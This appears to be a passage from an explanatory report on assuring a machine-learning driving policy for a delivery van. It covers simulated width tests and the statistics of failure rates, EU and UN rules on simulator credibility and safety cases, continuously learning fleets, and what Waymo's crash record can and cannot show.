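The width test is still useful. *Using simulation*, University of York guidance by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes simulation as one of the most important means of assurance for machine learning in control systems. In a simulator, an experimenter can give two policies the same corner, starting position and van, and change only the width. On a road, the weather and traffic would differ between the two drives, so finding out which policy was better would take many more drives. A simulated collision also costs almost nothing, and the experimenter can replay it to find out why it happened.

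The test can rule out a policy in far fewer turns than it needs to support a claim that the policy is safe. Suppose the company would accept a failure rate of at most 0.1% per turn. If the policy hits the kerb in three of its first 20 turns, the company can stop testing, because a policy that met the requirement would do that badly only about once in a million tests. To support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 turns without a failure.

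The claim that the van is safe covers every load, street and kind of weather it will meet. One bad combination can disprove that claim, however well the van does elsewhere, and if the combination is common enough to matter, it also shows that the van is unsafe. For example, if the van fails at a corner it will pass every day, that is reason enough to keep it off the road, even if nobody knows how it behaves on ice. The safety claim also depends on all five statements at the start of this section.

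A simulated failure can be misleading because the simulator may have the steering wrong, or the corner may be too tight for any van. The company can easily check both on a test track by having the policy drive the real van round the same corner, with foam blocks for kerbs, and then having a skilled driver or a specialist policy try it. If the policy fails and the driver or specialist policy succeeds, the company can rule out that policy in that van, but not the training method, because a policy trained the same way on wider vehicles might pass.

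### What the rules ask of simulation

The European Commission lets manufacturers use simulation to help show that a driverless vehicle is safe, but only after a *credibility assessment* of the simulator. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and how well it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The result determines which uses the simulator's evidence counts for.

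The manufacturer has to submit a "simulation handbook" that explains, among other things:

- which assumptions the models make and how these limit their use
- which parameters affect the results most, and how the manufacturer calibrated them
- how closely simulated and real results must agree for the test's purpose, and why that is close enough
- how uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models carries through to the results

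The regulation also requires manufacturers to separate epistemic uncertainty from uncertainty due to chance. If the results remain uncertain, the manufacturer must add a safety margin, much as the van company did when it set aside the turns with less than 15 cm of clearance. The approval authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests of the complete simulation system.

These demands are sensible, but most of the experiments in earlier sections probably wouldn't meet them. The regulation requires a record of what changed in each version of the simulator, for example, and Zhang and colleagues' repository doesn't list the changes to its simulator. This isn't a criticism of the repository, because research code has a different purpose. The assessment's main weakness is that it sets no numerical standard of accuracy. The manufacturer proposes and justifies the tolerance, so much depends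 on how rigorously the authority challenges it.

The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles also limits the scale of deployment, since a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit first for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. It leaves the credibility assessment unchanged.

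### The UN rules and safety cases

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It falls under a 1998 agreement, while a matching set of rules, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under one from 1958. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

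As of October 2026, Regulation No. 185 has been adopted but is not yet in force. The secretary of the working party behind it expects it to enter into force in January 2027. It applies to goods vehicles as well as passenger vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026), so it would cover the van. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers, because each country has to implement it through its own regulatory process (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Sidley).

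Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The five statements about the van outline one. A claim such as "the van keeps clear of the kerb" needs evidence, for example the 1,000 turns, and an argument for why turns in a simulator are evidence about turns on a road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

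This has an advantage for a system whose failures are hard to list in advance. If the test were a fixed set of 20 corners, manufacturers would have a reason to train on those corners. But an assessor has to judge whether the argument is sound, and a missing step can be hard to spot in a long document. A late change to the global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), helps a little by requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. An assessor who read that the van's simulator did not model load could ask for braking tests.

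UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the US regulator NHTSA asked for comments on 31 July 2026 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and the comment period runs for a year.

### A new vehicle or a driver that keeps learning

Under the EU regulation, a changed vehicle counts as a different type if it differs from the original in essential aspects, such as features that significantly influence how the automated system performs. The definition gives no figure for width or mass. A van with different brakes, blind spots and sensor positions would very probably need its own approval, but a slightly wider version of the same car might not. The decision therefore depends on evidence of how much width affects the policy, which a width test can supply.

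Manufacturers may also carry over documents and results from earlier credibility assessments. If a company had validated its simulator for cars, it could reuse the work on roads and weather for the van. Reusing the validation of steering and braking would be a mistake, because the change of vehicle affects those parts of the model.

The regulation covers changes to the driver by requiring an identifier for the approved software. Each recorded event, such as a collision, must show which version was running. This works well if the manufacturer retrains the policy centrally and sends the same update to every van. It works poorly if each van learns from its own drives, since a fleet of 1,500 could have 1,500 different drivers by the end of the first day. The manufacturer must also report every year that performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. That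 report might reveal that a policy had learned to drive badly, but only after it had done so on the road.

The UN's experts are preparing more specific advice. They plan to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and are also discussing credibility levels and safety margins for virtual tests in other vehicle regulations.

### Evidence from the road

Waymo's record, described in the previous section, shows about 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Unlike the results from the 1,000 simulated turns, it measures injuries directly, so it doesn't rely on boundary touches as a proxy for harm. It also doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy, because it comes from driving with real brakes and sensors among other drivers.

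Waymo's record comes from driverless taxis, which also limits what the delivery company can conclude from it. If Waymo put its software into a van, the van would start with no miles of its own. The human comparison group, which excludes freeways, has 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A van with the same rate would have a 34% chance of driving 5 million miles without a serious crash, and it would take about 14 million crash-free miles to show with 95% confidence that the van was at least as safe as the human drivers. Even then, the comparison would be with drivers of all kinds in those cities, whereas the EU's definition of unreasonable risk calls for a comparison with people doing similar delivery work.

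The wait could be shorter if the taxis' miles count as evidence about the van. To count them, the company would have to show that the taxis avoided crashes through skills that don't depend on the vehicle, such as yielding to pedestrians, and that the van brakes and detects other road users well enough to use those skills. Simulated tests with different widths, loads and sensor positions could help show this if drives in the real van confirmed a sample of the results.
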